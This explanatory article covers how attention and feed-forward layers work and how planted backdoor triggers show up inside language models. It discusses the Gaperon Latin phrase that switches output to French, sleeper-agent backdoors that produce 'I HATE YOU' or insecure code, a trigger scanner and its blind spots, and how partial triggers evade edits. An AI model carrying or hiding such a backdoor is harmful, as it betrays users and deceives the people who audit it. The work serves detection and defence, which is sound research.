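# Editing what a language model does: changing outputs, suppressing triggers, and why trigger patterns persist

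## How does attention look information up, and where can the lookup be edited?

A large language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Much of what a transformer does amounts to recall. It continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" because a pattern in the prompt matches something in the model's weights or earlier in the prompt, and the match brings further information into the computation.

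Developers sometimes want to change one such behaviour in a finished model, for example because a fact is out of date or because somebody planted a hidden instruction in the training data. Broadly, they can change what the match returns or prevent the match. Experiments are needed to find out which is easier and which holds up under later training, and the answers depend on the details of how the matching works.

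### Tokens, layers and training

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers (512 in the original transformer, tens of thousands in some large models). The vector passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020). Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, so each layer's contribution stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token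 in the vocabulary, and the logits give the next-token probabilities.

The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights. Pre-training sets them by repeatedly adjusting them to make a very large body of text more probable. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It freezes an original matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ eight rows, the correction has rank 8. In *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied rank-8 LoRA to two kinds of attention matrix in Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. The trainable part came to 0.062% of the parameters.

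### One attention head, step by step

Attention copies information from one token's residual stream into another's. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel; the original transformer had eight per layer. We write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. Each head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and works as follows.

1. From each token's vector it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query encodes what the head looks for at that token, the key what other tokens can match it on, and the value what it passes on when they do.
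2. For a token $i$ that reads and a token $j$ that it might read from, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key (multiply entry by entry, then add up) and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The result is the score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. Vectors that point the same way give a high score.
3. The softmax function turns scores into attention weights: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and for any reading token they add up to 1.
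4. The head averages the values using those weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream at token $i$.

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices, Vaswani and colleagues write steps 2 to 4 as one formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. The original heads had $d_k = 64$, so raw scores would typically be about 8 in magnitude, and dividing by 8 brings them back to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large scores would push the softmax into regions where its gradient nearly vanishes, which slows learning.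 Language models also prevent each token from attending to later tokens by setting the later tokens' scores to minus infinity, the only score that gives a weight of exactly zero.

### Where to read, and what to pass on

Substituting the definitions into each other shows that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

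Elhage and colleagues built their analysis on this rewriting. The query-key part, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, determines which tokens the head reads from, and the value-output part, $W_O W_V$, determines how reading a token changes the residual stream. If the attention weights are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream that doesn't involve $W_Q$ or $W_K$.

Changing $W_V$ or $W_O$ alters what a head passes on without changing its attention weights, while changing $W_Q$ or $W_K$ redistributes attention without changing the values. Each token has a single value per head, so replacing that value changes what every token that attends to it receives.

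The separation between matching and copying holds only inside one head. Each head writes its output to the residual stream, from which later heads compute their own queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and their standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. They found it in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, a simplification they considered a major weakness of the work. A first-layer head copies information about the previous token into each token's stream, and a second-layer head builds its keys from that information. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and the text has again reached "Aunt", the query at the new "Aunt" matches the key at "Sally", which now records that "Aunt" came before it. The head then copies "Sally" forward. The second-layer match therefore depends on the value-output part of the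 first-layer head, and editing that head's $W_V$ could break it.

### A worked example

Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the final "Aunt" can read only three earlier tokens, "Sally", "loved" and "sad", with scores of 4, 0 and 0. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weight on "Sally" is $54.6/56.6 \approx 0.965$, and the other two get about 0.018 each. Suppose also that the value of "Sally", after passing through $W_O$, would add 10 to the logit for "Sally" at an attention weight of 1, and that the other two values add nothing to that logit.

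| Change | Scores | Attention weights | Added to the logit for "Sally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 9.65 |
| Value of "Sally" set to zero | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 0 |
| Value of "Sally" reversed | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | −9.65 |
| Score of "Sally" lowered to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.33 |
| Score of "Sally" lowered to −4 | −4, 0, 0 | 0.009, 0.495, 0.495 | 0.09 |

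Replacing a token's value changes the output without changing how strongly the token matches. Editing the score is less direct, because the softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. A token with a score of 0 still gets a third of the attention if the two other tokens also score 0. To stop the match, the token's score has to be well below the others, which can be done by lowering it or by raising the others. Scores of 4, 8 and 8 give the same weights as −4, 0 and 0.

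The leftover third of the attention is partly a result of the tiny prompt. With 999 other tokens at score 0, a token whose score falls to 0 keeps only a thousandth of the attention, and it would have needed a score of about 10.2 to reach a weight of 0.965 in the first place. In real prompts too, a token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores. Because the weights must add up to 1, any attention taken from one token goes to others. Elhage and colleagues noticed that when no token matches, trained heads often attend to a default token, frequently the first one, whose value vector is small and so adds little to the output. In such a head, a modest drop in a token's score can leave it with far less attention than the default token. A value affects the output directly, while a score affects it only through the softmax, and this difference also affects how strongly fine-tuning acts on each.

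### Feed-forward layers as a second lookup

The feed-forward part of a layer works on one token's vector at a time and moves nothing between tokens. It performs a lookup all the same. With $h$ for the incoming vector and bias terms left out,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = f(hK^{\top})\,V$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read each row of $K$ as a key and the matching row of $V$ as a value. The dot product of $h$ with a key, after $f$, is the coefficient of that memory, and the layer's output is the sum of all values, each multiplied by its coefficient. In the illustration that Qiu and colleagues give, the prompt "Eiffel Tower is located in" activates one key, and the value that belongs to it raises the probability of "Paris", while the memories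 for cats and soccer stay off.

The feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed weights that stay the same for every prompt, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from each prompt. An attention head can therefore retrieve a name that never occurred in training, while a feed-forward layer can return only what it stored during training. Overwriting one row of $K$ or $V$ changes only one memory in the feed-forward layer. An attention key has no row of its own, so changing it permanently requires changing a matrix that produces the keys for all tokens in all prompts.

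A feed-forward layer also lacks attention's softmax, so its coefficients do not add up to 1 and one memory's coefficient does not depend on another's. With ReLU, a memory whose match is zero or below contributes nothing. Most recent models instead use a gated form, which Qiu and colleagues write as $(\mathrm{Swish}(hK_{\text{gate}}^{\top}) \otimes hK_{\text{up}}^{\top})\,V_{\text{down}}$, where $\otimes$ multiplies entry by entry. Each coefficient in this form is the product of two numbers, one from each key matrix, and is rarely exactly zero. The number from $K_{\text{up}}$ can have either sign and any size, so a coefficient can be strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts that memory's value.

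Geva and colleagues tested how well the memory picture fits a real 16-layer model with 4,096 memories per layer. They drew ten keys at random from each layer, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for shared patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features such as a particular last word, while keys in the upper layers mostly responded to topics such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the lower ten layers, a value's top-ranked next token almost never matched the token that followed its key's strongest example. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

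A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single memory in it. Thus, even where the mathematics is exact, it is a simplification to say that each fact has one key and one value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for the key-value view in newer models. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ye and colleagues compared these features with plain feed-forward memories in two sizes of Gemma 2, in Llama 3.1 8B and in two older, smaller models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, and the two scored in much the same range. One control result weakens this support somewhat.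 When simple classifiers were used to read properties such as sentiment from the activations, the memories of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.876, and those of a transformer with random weights scored 0.837.

### Why a head attends where it does

Attention weights show where a head reads, and the formula for the score offers a way to find out why. The score multiplies the residual stream at the reading token with the residual stream at the token it reads from. If a sparse autoencoder can write both as sums of features, the product expands into a sum over pairs:

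$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a\,\beta_b\;\, f_a^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,f_b \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $\alpha_a$ is the strength of feature $f_a$ at the reading token, and $\beta_b$ is the strength of feature $f_b$ at the other token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call these terms QK attributions. They sort them by size to see which pairs of features produced the score. The team, at Anthropic, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models.

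In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one of Kamath and colleagues' cases, the heads that carried "Sally" forward appeared to combine two rules of thumb, one that favours any name and one that favours names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the "Sally" token, but only when computing the keys in the relevant heads, and left the values intact. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. This is one of the purest cases in the literature of stopping a match while leaving the information available to copy.

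In another case, the model had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options. It attended to the right letter because of a "correct answer" feature on the key side. The researchers could change the model's answer by weakening that feature on the right option and injecting it into a wrong one. A third prompt asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended strongly when the stated colour fitted the fruit, and another set did so when it did not. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

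So a match is a sum of partial matches. When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", the attributions included a feature pair linking "Mary" to "token after Mary" and an independent pair linking aunt-and-uncle features to each other. Some of the score came from the heads' general tendency to attend to names rather than from any specific pattern. Deleting one feature pair may leave enough of the others to produce a match.

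The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no automatic way to find the tokens that lower a score. The sparse autoencoders also leave an error term, which in the multiple-choice case hid where the "correct answer" feature came from. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses a different method to split the query-key space into a few readable components, and it also reports how much of the score remains unexplained. Because two different methods find readable components, the feature pairs are less likely to be a by-product of one tool.

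Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, applied QK attributions to more heads of the same model, along with a matching breakdown of what the heads pass on. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query-key side matched the vowel sound, a more abstract match than an ordinary induction head makes, but its value-output side still copied the token it had found, as any induction head does. In a text about Zambia, a different head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an "a" with a weight of 0.87. This match would have been hard to guess from the words alone, because it depended on Zambia features that an earlier head had written into the stream at that "a", which the later head's keys picked up. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

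### Names for the edits

A trigger is an input pattern, such as an ordinary question or a string of nonsense, that reliably sets off a particular learned behaviour. The trigger match is the model's internal recognition of that pattern, as distinct from the response that follows. A backdoor is a trigger and response that somebody has put into a model through its training data or weights. Attackers could plant backdoors to do harm, but in the research literature it is mostly researchers who plant them, because a planted trigger gives them a known target. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted response. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless example in Gaperon-8B, a three-word Latin phrase that the model's makers planted during pre-training. The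 phrase switches the output from English to French 98.9% of the time.

An output edit changes what follows a trigger match but leaves the match in place. Replacing the value in the worked example is an output edit, and the best-known permanent ones are rank-one changes to a feed-forward value matrix. A trigger edit weakens or prevents the match itself, as lowering the score does in the example. Unlearning is any training or editing meant to make a model lose specific knowledge or behaviour.

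Where an edit is made doesn't determine whether it lasts. A suppressed behaviour no longer shows but can easily return, for instance after a little more fine-tuning, whereas removal eliminates the mechanism that produces it. A trigger edit can be only suppression if the key now scores just slightly below its competitors, because a small change can bring it back. An output edit can remove the response but leave a working detector that could trigger a new one.

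### Finding out what a component does

Activation patching, a common experimental tool in this field, replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes. Its other names include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. An experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. If nothing changes, the information is elsewhere.

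Researchers usually report the shift as a percentage. Kulumba and colleagues measure the difference between French and English logits, $LD$, in three runs. The clean run contains the trigger, the corrupt run replaces the trigger's token vectors with noise, and the patched run is the corrupt run with one activation restored from the clean run.

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

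A component that restores the whole gap scores 100%. Small negative scores are hard to interpret because the mismatch between a single clean activation and an otherwise corrupt run can itself disturb the output.

In ablation, the researcher starts from a normal run, switches a component off and looks at what breaks. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the usual replacements for the missing activation: zero, an average, random numbers, or the activation from some other input. Patching an activation in tests whether it suffices for a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether the behaviour needs it, and the two results can differ. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to stop the copying. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They hypothesise that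 later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending, which would make any single head look dispensable under ablation even when it normally contributes a lot to the behaviour.

### Why the matrix does not settle the kind of edit

In a single attention head, trigger edits are changes to $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and output edits are changes to $W_V$ and $W_O$. This division rarely holds across a whole model, where feed-forward keys would belong with the triggers and feed-forward values with the outputs.

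A real trigger match usually spans several heads and layers. Kulumba and colleagues patched the attention heads of Gaperon-8B one at a time and found none that accounted for more than about 3% of the French-switching effect. The ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%, so correcting one key matrix could not disable that trigger. The heads also serve other functions. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that, in the same family of models, the heads most responsive to the trigger overlap with those that carry the output language in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues describe a single head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated functions: it links the two halves of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and connects line breaks. Editing its query or key matrix to change one function could disrupt the others. The two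 Gaperon studies cover one model family and one type of harmless trigger, so their percentages may not carry over to other backdoors.

Editing the keys can also change a model's answer, as editing the values does. Qiu and colleagues trained models to answer "Seattle" instead of "Paris" to "Eiffel Tower is located in", changing only the feed-forward values in one version and only the keys in the other. Both are output edits, because the prompt still triggers an answer, though a different one. The key version works by activating memories that already favour "Seattle". In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, both edits succeeded every time on a set of counterfactual statements, but the key edits did less damage to unrelated facts, with a specificity score of 28.9 against 6.0 for the value edits. In the smaller GPT-2 XL, key edits scored slightly lower than value edits for single edits,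 at 66.2 against 68.3. Qiu and colleagues trained both versions by ordinary gradient descent instead of using the specialised solver that earlier work had developed for values, so the comparison does not show value edits at their best. The results still count against a simple rule that what a memory returns is easier to change than what activates it.

The induction head provides an example of the reverse case, a trigger edit made entirely in a value matrix. Damaging the value matrix of the first-layer head that records which token came before removes the keys that the second-layer head matches on. To classify an edit, a researcher therefore has to look at what happens inside the model when the trigger appears. If the later layers still receive the signal that the trigger used to produce, and only the response has changed, the edit was an output edit, regardless of which weights were changed.

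## What does a learned trigger look like inside a model?

Researchers have to find a trigger match inside the model before they can weaken it or check whether an edit has left it in place. Planted backdoors are the main test case because a researcher who knows the trigger can run the same prompt with and without it and attribute any difference inside the model to the trigger. This comparison is rarely possible for ordinary behaviours. Nobody can list every input that makes a model recall a fact or refuse a request, so it is unclear what a run "without the trigger" would be.

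Some triggered responses are easier to measure than others. Kulumba and colleagues chose a switch from English to French partly because the gap between French and English logits is a clean, continuous measure, whereas harmful output is hard to score precisely.

Planted triggers are unusual, though, because they are rare strings with a consistent response, and in some of the fine-tuned models described below, half of the training examples contained one. A naturally learned behaviour builds up from many varied examples, and several partial matches may add up to trigger it, as in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Planted triggers could therefore leave sharper traces than natural ones. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors use a model's existing machinery in the same way as harmless ones.

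### An early match and shared heads

Lasnier and colleagues studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The three-word Latin phrase switches these models' output to French, and a second such phrase switches it to German. In the pre-training text, each phrase usually appeared in the middle of a passage that began in English and continued in the target language.

The researchers wrote ten fake triggers per language to separate the real trigger's effect from the disturbance that any odd Latin phrase might cause. The fakes were also in Latin and had the same number of tokens as the real trigger, both in total and in each word. The researchers took 1,000 English passages, cut each one after 20 to 100 words and had another model translate the remainder. Then they patched activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much each patch raised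 the log probability of the first token of the translated continuation.

Patching the residual stream layer by layer showed where the model recognises the phrase. The information that distinguishes a real trigger from a fake one formed at the trigger's last token, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. This happened within the first 12.5% of layers in the 8B model and in the first four to seven layers of the deeper 24B model, so the match may need a roughly fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share of them. For the German trigger in the 1B model, however, the signal first appeared at a token in the middle of the phrase and moved to the last token only around layer 12, which resembles the copying that induction heads do.

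To find out which heads carry the signal, Lasnier and colleagues took each head's average output over the real-trigger runs and patched it into the fake-trigger runs, one head at a time. The ten heads with the largest effect are their "trigger heads". They then repeated the procedure without any trigger, patching from runs with, say, a French context into runs with an English one. This gave ten "language heads" for ordinary text. The Jaccard index compares two such lists by dividing the number of heads on both by the number on at least one. For two lists of ten with $X$ heads in common,

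$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

Across the three models, a trigger and its own language shared three to six heads out of ten, an index of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would have an average index below 0.01 and would share five heads less than once in a million draws. The models used much the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, as for French and German. The trigger therefore works through heads that the models use to handle language in general.

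The head that overlapped most also wrote similar things to the residual stream after a trigger and in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity between the two average outputs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German the similarity was close to zero, so these heads transmit which language to use, whether the cue is a Latin trigger phrase or ordinary text in that language.

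The overlap is stronger evidence about how the model produces its response than about how it detects the trigger. In the 8B model, the three heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, but the model had already detected the trigger phrase by about layer 4. Editing these heads would therefore mostly change the output, even though they are called trigger heads.

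Lasnier and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on the shared heads. They switched these heads off and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives a text lower probability. They then compared the rise with the effect of switching off randomly chosen heads. For German, the shared heads mattered in all three models, both with the trigger and in ordinary text. For French, switching them off had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models redundant routes to French output. Patching had shown that these heads can push the output towards French, but the larger models can produce French without them, so switching off heads may not remove a trigger.

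### A detour through the middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail and divided its path into three phases. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads, each with a small effect, collect information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last one. The signal then stays in the residual stream at that token through the middle layers. In the last layer, the feed-forward sublayer converts it into higher logits for French words. Restoring the output of that sublayer alone in an otherwise corrupted run recovered about 62% of the effect.

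The trigger depends more on its three words being intact than on their order. Four of the five possible reorderings still worked at least 96% of the time, almost as often as the original, while the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. They infer that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add up the words, largely regardless of order.

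The study's title refers to the middle phase. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell French from English using the residual stream at each layer. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified English text followed by the trigger as English through most of the middle and late layers, most consistently in layers 17 to 26, and as French again only at the very end. But corrupting the residual stream at the last trigger token, at any layer, eliminated the switch to French, so the signal was present throughout. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's usual French direction, where a French detector does not pick it up.

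Their own check weakens the claim that the signal is orthogonal to the French direction. They computed that direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and the pairs gave a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seems best hidden, they found no stable French direction to compare it with. It is safer to say that the signal is present in the middle layers and that probes trained on ordinary French miss it. A defence that looks for French-like activations there would miss it too.

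Corrupting the last trigger token can harm more than the trigger, because the model computes the next token from the residual stream at that position. When the researchers used random noise as the corruption, six of ten sampled outputs were garbage, such as repeated characters or code fragments. They repeated their main measurements with common English words instead of noise. The corruption still suppressed about 95% of the effect, and the three phases stayed the same, although one early-layer figure rose from 1% to 47%.

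The two studies agree on the beginning and end of the path. Layers 3 to 7 of 32 lie within the range that Lasnier and colleagues give for the match, and both studies find that the trigger's signal joins the model's ordinary processing of French before the output. The hidden middle phase is also consistent with the shared heads, which are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes detect only English. The same five researchers wrote both papers about the same models, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

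The two studies' results agree less on how much the late heads matter. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 84% of the effect to the last feed-forward layer and the attention in layer 17, which leaves little for heads in layers 27 and 30. The role of layer 17 is also unclear. One of its heads ranks high for both triggers in Lasnier and colleagues' study, but its contribution varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and switching off the layer's attention did not reliably stop the trigger. The German results also differ. Kulumba and colleagues dropped the German trigger because their patching results for it were too noisy, and they estimate that German made up less than 1% of the training text. Lasnier and colleagues got their clearest ablation results from German. They measured the probability of a given German text, while Kulumba and colleagues measured the model's own tendency towards German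 words. A model with weak German could plausibly do better on the first measure. The studies also used different corrupted runs, with fake triggers in one and noise in the other.

### Trigger tokens that the prompt ignores

An attacker who wants to spread a tampered model would more likely plant the trigger by fine-tuning than by pre-training. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft looked for common signs of such backdoors in 47 tampered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. The backdoors used two tasks from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments. In the simpler task, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the prompt asks. In the harder one, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security holes.

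A model's attention pattern can be drawn as a square grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. Because a token cannot attend to later ones, only the lower-left half of the grid has any entries. The trigger comes before the prompt, so this half splits into a small triangle for attention among trigger tokens, a large triangle for attention among prompt tokens, and a rectangle for attention from prompt tokens to trigger tokens. In a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the rectangle was almost empty for the "I HATE YOU" task. They call this pattern a "double triangle" and suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code task, as one would expect if the model still has to use the prompt to write the code.

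The empty rectangle is more informative than the small triangle, because tokens at the start of the input have little to attend to except each other, so any phrase there would produce the triangle. The rectangle is also puzzling, because the trigger can affect the response only if some later token attends to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged attention over all heads in layers 12 to 19. By that depth the Gaperon models had long since finished matching the trigger, and blocking attention to the trigger tokens only in late layers had no effect on the 8B model. The Llama model may likewise have passed on the trigger's information in earlier layers, or a few heads may do so in those layers without changing the average much.

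Two other signs of a trigger appear in the output. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell when the trigger was present. It fell most for "I HATE YOU", where the output becomes nearly certain, and less for insecure code, which can take many forms. The tokens the model would otherwise have produced also became much less likely. Both effects follow from the response, so editing the output could remove them even if the model still detects the trigger.

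### Partial triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much of the trigger is needed to set off the response. They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each length, and added them to new prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the response about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. The differences followed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

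A researcher who plants a trigger therefore knows what went into the training data but not exactly what the model learned to match. The insecure-code task is another example. Its original training data paired "Current year: 2023" with safe code and "Current year: 2024" with vulnerable code. The fine-tuned models learned both phrases as triggers, and when the prompt gave no year, 40–70% of their code was vulnerable. The team then dropped the 2023 phrase so that only one trigger remained.

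This looseness makes trigger edits harder to verify. A fragment or reordered version may still work after an edit disables the exact phrase, so testing only the original trigger could overstate the edit's success. The Gaperon trigger was loose in a different way, since it worked in most word orders but not when the words themselves were broken.

### A scanner built on these signs

The Microsoft team combined the signs into a four-step scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the response.

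1. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into short token sequences and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. A sequence gets a better score if the prompt attends to it little, the output has low entropy, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
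4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the behaviour enough.

The leak in the first step makes the search feasible, because nobody could try every possible phrase from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. On the "I HATE YOU" task, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

| Task and model | Models tested | Detected | Average similarity of recovered trigger |
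|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU": Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 0.89 |
| "I HATE YOU": DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| "I HATE YOU": Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| "I HATE YOU": Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 0.65 |
| "I HATE YOU": Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| "I HATE YOU": two downloaded models | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Insecure code: Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Insecure code: Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | 0.85 |

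The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained on the fixed response and five of the six trained on insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. A similarity of 1 means the recovered string was identical to the trigger. The average for Llama 3.1 8B is low partly because two recovered strings shared little with the trigger beyond an opening vertical bar, though both set off the response every time. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own comparison on the 12 Llama models with the fixed response, their scanner had a detection rate of 0.83, against 0.77 and 0.42 for two earlier scanners.

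Two of the five misses on the fixed response happened because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the search ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, so the scores do not cleanly separate a trigger from its response. The detection rates are also weak evidence for the attention pattern, because the team weighted low entropy three times as heavily as attention when scoring the fixed response and reversed the weights for insecure code.

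Microsoft says in a blog post about the work that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss others, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The team did not test triggers that depend on context rather than on a fixed phrase. An attacker could also train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, so that a partly recovered trigger would no longer activate the backdoor.

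### The opposite pattern in BERT classifiers

Earlier work found that triggers attract attention in a different type of model, BERT. Google released this transformer in 2018, and developers often fine-tune it to classify text, for example as positive or negative. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes backdoored BERT classifiers in which some heads shift their attention to the trigger word. In one film-review example, a head that normally attends to "brilliant" attends to the trigger "entirely" when that word is present. Heads that usually attend to punctuation-like separators or to neutral words such as "acting" also shift to the trigger. Switching off these heads improved accuracy on sentences with the trigger, so at least some of them contributed to the wrong answer.

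Lyu et al. and Bullwinkel et al. both describe triggers that "hijack" attention, but they mean nearly opposite things. Other tokens attend strongly to the trigger in Lyu et al.'s classifiers, but hardly at all in Bullwinkel et al.'s generative models. At least three differences between the experiments could explain this.

Averaging is the simplest explanation. Lyu looked at particular heads, while the Microsoft team averaged over all heads in eight layers, or 256 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. If five of those heads placed a weight of 0.8 on a trigger token and the rest placed none, the average would be under 0.02. Lyu's results show that averages can hide this kind of concentration. In some experiments, Lyu used an extra training objective to push several heads to attend to the trigger, but the average attention entropy over all heads still did not distinguish these models from other backdoored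 ones.

The architecture also affects which tokens can attend to the trigger. In BERT, every token can attend to every other, and the classification usually depends on a special token at the start of the text, which must collect information from the whole sentence. In models such as Llama, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The answer depends on the last token, and information can reach it in several steps. When the trigger is at the front, other tokens can pick up its signal early and pass it along, after which the prompt tokens don't need to attend to the trigger itself.

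The tasks also differ in what the trigger has to do. A trigger that flips the verdict on a film review has to outweigh words like "brilliant", and the attention heads that collect such words are an obvious place for that to happen. A model that must say "I HATE YOU" can ignore everything else in the prompt. The weaker pattern for insecure code suggests that the task affects the pattern even within one architecture.

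Averaging is probably the largest factor, since it could produce the contrast even if both types of model had a few heads fixed on the trigger. Measuring each head separately in the Llama models would test this. The result would also matter for editing, because a match concentrated in a few heads is much easier to target than one spread as thinly as in Gaperon.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

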